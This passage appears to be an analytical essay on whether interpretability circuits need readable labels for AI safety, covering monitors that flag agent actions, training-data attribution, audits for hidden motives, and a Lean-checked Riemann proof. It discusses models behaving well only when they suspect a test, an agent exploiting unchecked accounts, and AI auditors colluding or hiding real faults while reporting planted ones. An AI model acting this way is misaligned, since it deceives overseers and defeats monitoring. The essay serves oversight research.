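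*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal signal that carries information, from its *content*, which is whatever the signal represents, usually something outside the network. An unlabelled circuit lists only vehicles, and a label adds a proposed content for one of them. The label is therefore a claim about how the network relates to the world.

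Agreeing on what "explanation" means would not settle how useful a circuit is for safety. The SmartVault's alarm sounds when a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, but because the circuit is unlabelled, the operators don't know what set it off. This is true whether the circuit may represent a real explanation, as Craver's view allows, or isn't an explanation, as Wilkenfeld's view implies. A more useful question is what labels let people do, and whether people can do it another way.

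### Deciding what to do after an alarm

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and a monitor flags its decision to change a password. Node 812, which was never active on the trusted data, accounts for most of the decision. If the operators had an accurate label such as "the old password has leaked", they would probably let the agent continue. If the label were "nobody checks this account", they would stop the agent and look for other accounts it had changed. With only the node's number, they have to treat both cases the same way.

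The operators can still choose a response in advance, such as blocking every flagged action until a person has examined it. Whether this is worth the money depends on how much harm a missed case would do. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 201 plans and one involved tampering. Suppose that examining a plan costs $500. If the tampering would cause $1 million of damage, the expected loss from letting a flagged plan through is about $5,000, so it makes sense to examine them all for about $100,000. If the damage would be $50,000, the expected loss is only about $250 per plan, and examining them all costs more than it saves. An accurate label would help here by identifying the few plans worth examining. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, the operators would examine or cancel every flagged plan anyway, and labels would mainly save them money.

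A program could also group the alarms by which nodes caused them. If the 200 harmless plans fell into ten groups, the operators could examine a few from each. But the tampering might fall into the same group as some harmless plans, so the operators could miss it if they cleared a group after examining only part of it.

### Foreseeing behaviour in untested situations

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that people need to know how a system works as a whole to anticipate what it will do in new situations, because there are usually too many possible inputs to test. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone.

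Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. A method that highlighted the important part of the image would have pointed to the piece of paper, but would not have shown why CLIP relied on the word instead of the fruit. Researchers studying CLIP's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made CLIP's mistakes easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

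An unlabelled circuit for recognising phones might contain the same neurons as a labelled one, but the list of neurons would give researchers no reason to test them with handwriting. The best substitute for labels is an automated search for inputs that change the model's answer. It could find that a paper label does this if it were allowed to add text to images. Somebody would have to choose which changes to allow and decide that an apple with "phone" written on it is still an apple, just as they must specify the right answers for a compact proof.

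Even with human-readable labels, people could not predict what would happen in every new situation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that mechanistic interpretability explains a model, whereas people use systems that may combine the model with tools or other models. They compare groups of AI agents to a flock of birds, whose movements may be hard to understand by studying one bird. Kästner and Crook also accept that knowing a model's mechanisms won't let people precisely predict its effects on society.

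### Noticing that the explanation is wrong

When people can read an explanation, they can challenge it. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied a group of neurons in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that seemed to detect curves. A sceptic could suggest that the neurons recognised only a limited set of curved objects. The researchers therefore tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that their responses didn't depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. One researcher then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, using the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit had about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

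Both experiments started from the word "curve", which gave the researcher a rival hypothesis to rule out and something to build. Without the word, a program could still search for inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree most. This would show where the circuit is unfaithful, but it would not reveal a human simulator, because a circuit can match one perfectly.

Readability also makes some errors harder to notice. The students who learned about black holes had no trouble following the lecture. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. The fact that a label is easy to understand is therefore no evidence that it is true, and people should test it at least as much as they would test the bare circuit.

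### Finding the cause in training

Readable descriptions can help people trace a fault to its origin. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, such descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

An unlabelled alarm would have added little, because anyone could see that the reply was in the wrong language. The researchers needed the cause. *Training-data attribution*, another family of methods that Barez and colleagues survey, looks for the cause without interpreting any activation. One such method, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training. For a training example *z* and a later input and reply *x*, it calculates

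influence of *z* on *x* = sum over saved copies *t* of η_t × [∇loss(*z*; *w*_t) · ∇loss(*x*; *w*_t)],

where *w*_t are the weights of copy *t* and η_t is the size of the training steps at that point. Each ∇loss is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. If the two directions are similar, a training step that makes the model better at *z* also makes the reply in *x* more likely.

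Researchers could have used an English question and its Russian reply as *x*. The faulty examples taught the model to reply this way, so they would probably have ranked highly, and a person reading them would have noticed the untranslated answers. Training examples are a good substitute for a readable explanation because they are usually text that people can read, even when the network isn't readable. The main obstacles are that calculating gradients for a very large training set takes a lot of computation, and that many faults come from the combined effect of thousands of unremarkable examples.

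### Two audits without the training data

An auditor who can't see the training data can't use this substitute. The AI auditor in Anthropic's 2026 test had no such access when it tried to name the hidden motive that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained to have. It succeeded more often when it could use readable descriptions, though even then it failed at least 85 percent of the time. With unlabelled features, an auditor might have found that the same few were active whenever the model behaved oddly, which would suggest a common cause. It could also have switched those features off to see whether the odd behaviour stopped. Those findings might be enough for a developer to delay a release, but the auditor would still have failed the test, because a list of features doesn't identify a motive.

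In another of Anthropic's audits, the descriptions showed signs that Claude sometimes suspected a coding task was a test, although it never said so in its replies. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

An unlabelled signal could have led to a similar conclusion here. Researchers could train a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations, remove the direction it uses from the model's activations, and run the tests again. If the model then behaved worse, they would have reason to give its earlier good behaviour less weight. They wouldn't have to decide whether the direction represented a belief about being tested or, as Šekrst and Geld suggest, only a reaction to artificial-sounding prompts. But to choose the two sets of prompts, they would already need to suspect that the difference between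 tests and real use mattered, and a readable description can raise that suspicion.

### Evidence for courts, regulators and the public

Few members of the public will examine a circuit, with or without labels. Kästner and Crook argue that laypeople's trust in a technology often depends on their belief that someone understands it deeply. A company with only unlabelled circuits would have trouble justifying that belief.

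People who cannot read a detector's explanations could still judge it by its past accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle, and say that people can believe an oracle only for outside reasons, such as its track record. A regulator could collect such evidence about an unlabelled detector by planting faults in some models, keeping secret which ones, and counting how many the detector catches and how often it raises false alarms. A court could understand those error rates without understanding the detector. This kind of test works less well for the failures that worry safety researchers most, because those failures may be new and look nothing like the planted ones.

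The law sometimes requires an explanation in words. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the text of the European Union's AI Act as of 27 July 2026, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. The right is narrow:

- The decision must rely on the output of a system in one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education or essential services. Critical infrastructure is on that list, but Article 86 excludes it.
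- The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The duty falls on the organisation that used the system to make the decision, and other EU or national laws can restrict it.
- The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. In the view of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, this gives priority to the right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

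Some systems in these areas also fall outside the high-risk category. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), a provider can judge for itself that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task.

It is unclear when people can start to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. A guide from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry for social affairs, gave the date as 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act, postponing sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't directly cover it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed part.

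Even when the right applies, the organisation has to explain only the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Suppose a bank refuses a loan after an AI system gives the applicant a low credit score. A list of node numbers would not be clear or meaningful to the applicant, but the bank wouldn't need to label the nodes either. It could explain how much weight its staff gave the score and which facts in the application lowered it. Kästner and Crook describe *counterfactual explanations*, which identify changes to the input that would have led to a different result, such as an income $3,000 higher. A program can find these by trying different inputs, without examining the network's internals.

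Article 86 therefore gives developers little legal reason to label circuits. It also wouldn't help the public learn whether an advanced model was planning something dangerous, because it concerns decisions about individual people.

### Knowledge that transfers to other models

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies names. In another model, head 9.9 may do something unrelated or may not exist, so researchers who know only that head 9.9 matters have learned nothing about that model. If they know that a head can copy names, they can test every head in the other model for that function. In Williams and colleagues' terms, two models may represent the same content with different vehicles.

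Kästner and Crook expect such knowledge to transfer, and use this to answer the objection that interpretability is too slow to keep up with new models. They cite Cao and Yamins's argument that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to develop similar internal functions, and add that developers are settling on similar architectures. These reasons are theoretical, and circuit studies give some grounds for caution. Wu and colleagues found that even a single model could use almost entirely different edges for the same grammatical task when the template changed.

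Even without labels, a program could run the same sentences through a model and its successor and match nodes whose activity rises and falls together. Developers could then carry over a list of suspicious nodes, if the two models divide computation among their nodes in similar ways. They could also repeat the automated search on each new model. That may be enough for monitoring, but it wouldn't give researchers general knowledge, such as what kinds of mechanism usually develop when a model learns to please its users, that they could use to choose a safer training method before training the next model.

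### Labelling only what the alarm points to

Most of these losses matter only once something looks wrong, so one compromise is to monitor with unlabelled internals and label only the parts responsible for an alarm. Suppose a monitor handles a million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long, and flags one in a thousand. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing one activation per token in every conversation would take 500 billion tokens a day. Describing 20 activations in each flagged conversation would take 10 million tokens a day.

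However, the flagged parts may be the hardest to label. The usual automatic method looks for what the passages that most activate a feature have in common, and a node that was inactive on all the trusted data has few such passages. If node 4 in the SmartVault is active for the first time when a robber sets up a screen at night, "screen", "night" and "object near the camera" all fit. The operators could learn more by changing one detail of the plan at a time. If node 4 stays active when the robber does the same thing at noon, but not when he comes without the screen, "screen" is a better label than "night".

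People reviewing a flagged node need to know what it affects as well as what it represents. The label "displays a diamond" for node 5 is much more useful to someone who knows that node 6 predicts the camera image. It would help to label the trusted circuit in advance, which is a limited job if the circuit is small. The rest of the network could stay unlabeled until an alarm requires labels.

Anyone who labels a node after an alarm may also expect to find something sinister. The operators could reduce this bias by mixing flagged nodes with ordinary ones and not telling the labeller, human or AI, which are which.

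Labelling on demand can't help when there is no alarm, for example when a harmful mechanism was already common in the trusted data. Developers could label a random sample of the trusted circuit's nodes, giving priority to those with the largest effects.

### Letting an AI read the explanation

People could instead give the unlabelled circuit to an AI and ask it questions. The AI might handle graphs with tens of thousands of edges and use concepts that people have no words for. Whether people could rely on its answers matters more than whether it would understand the circuit in the philosophers' sense.

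If the AI replies in English, it has produced labels, which are difficult to check. If it replies only "block this action", people again have to rely on evidence from outside the explanation to decide whether to trust it. They could build a record of its accuracy by asking for predictions that a program can check. For instance, an AI that attributes a decision to node 812 should be able to predict how the decision will change when someone switches that node off, and which new inputs will activate the node. Correct predictions would show that the AI had learned something about the circuit, though it could still lie about a case that nobody could check.

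When people rely on an AI to read an explanation they cannot read themselves, the choice of AI matters. A model that shares the goals of the model it is examining might hide a problem, and a weaker model that people trust might miss it. Asking several different models separately would make collusion harder, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Planting faults can show how often the AI misses them by accident. These tests are less informative about deliberate concealment, because a dishonest AI could report the faults it recognised as planted and stay silent about real ones.

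### Certainty without understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians faced a similar choice in 2026. That September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but insisted that solving them was only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof had 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day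 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer, along with a later version of 76,000 lines, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines to become certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which supports the idea that people can rely on an argument they don't understand. But they did have to understand the statement being proved. That statement is short, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for well over a century, so they could confirm that the Lean version stated it correctly. A proof checker could do the same for an AI model only after somebody had written an equally exact statement of what it means for the model to be safe.
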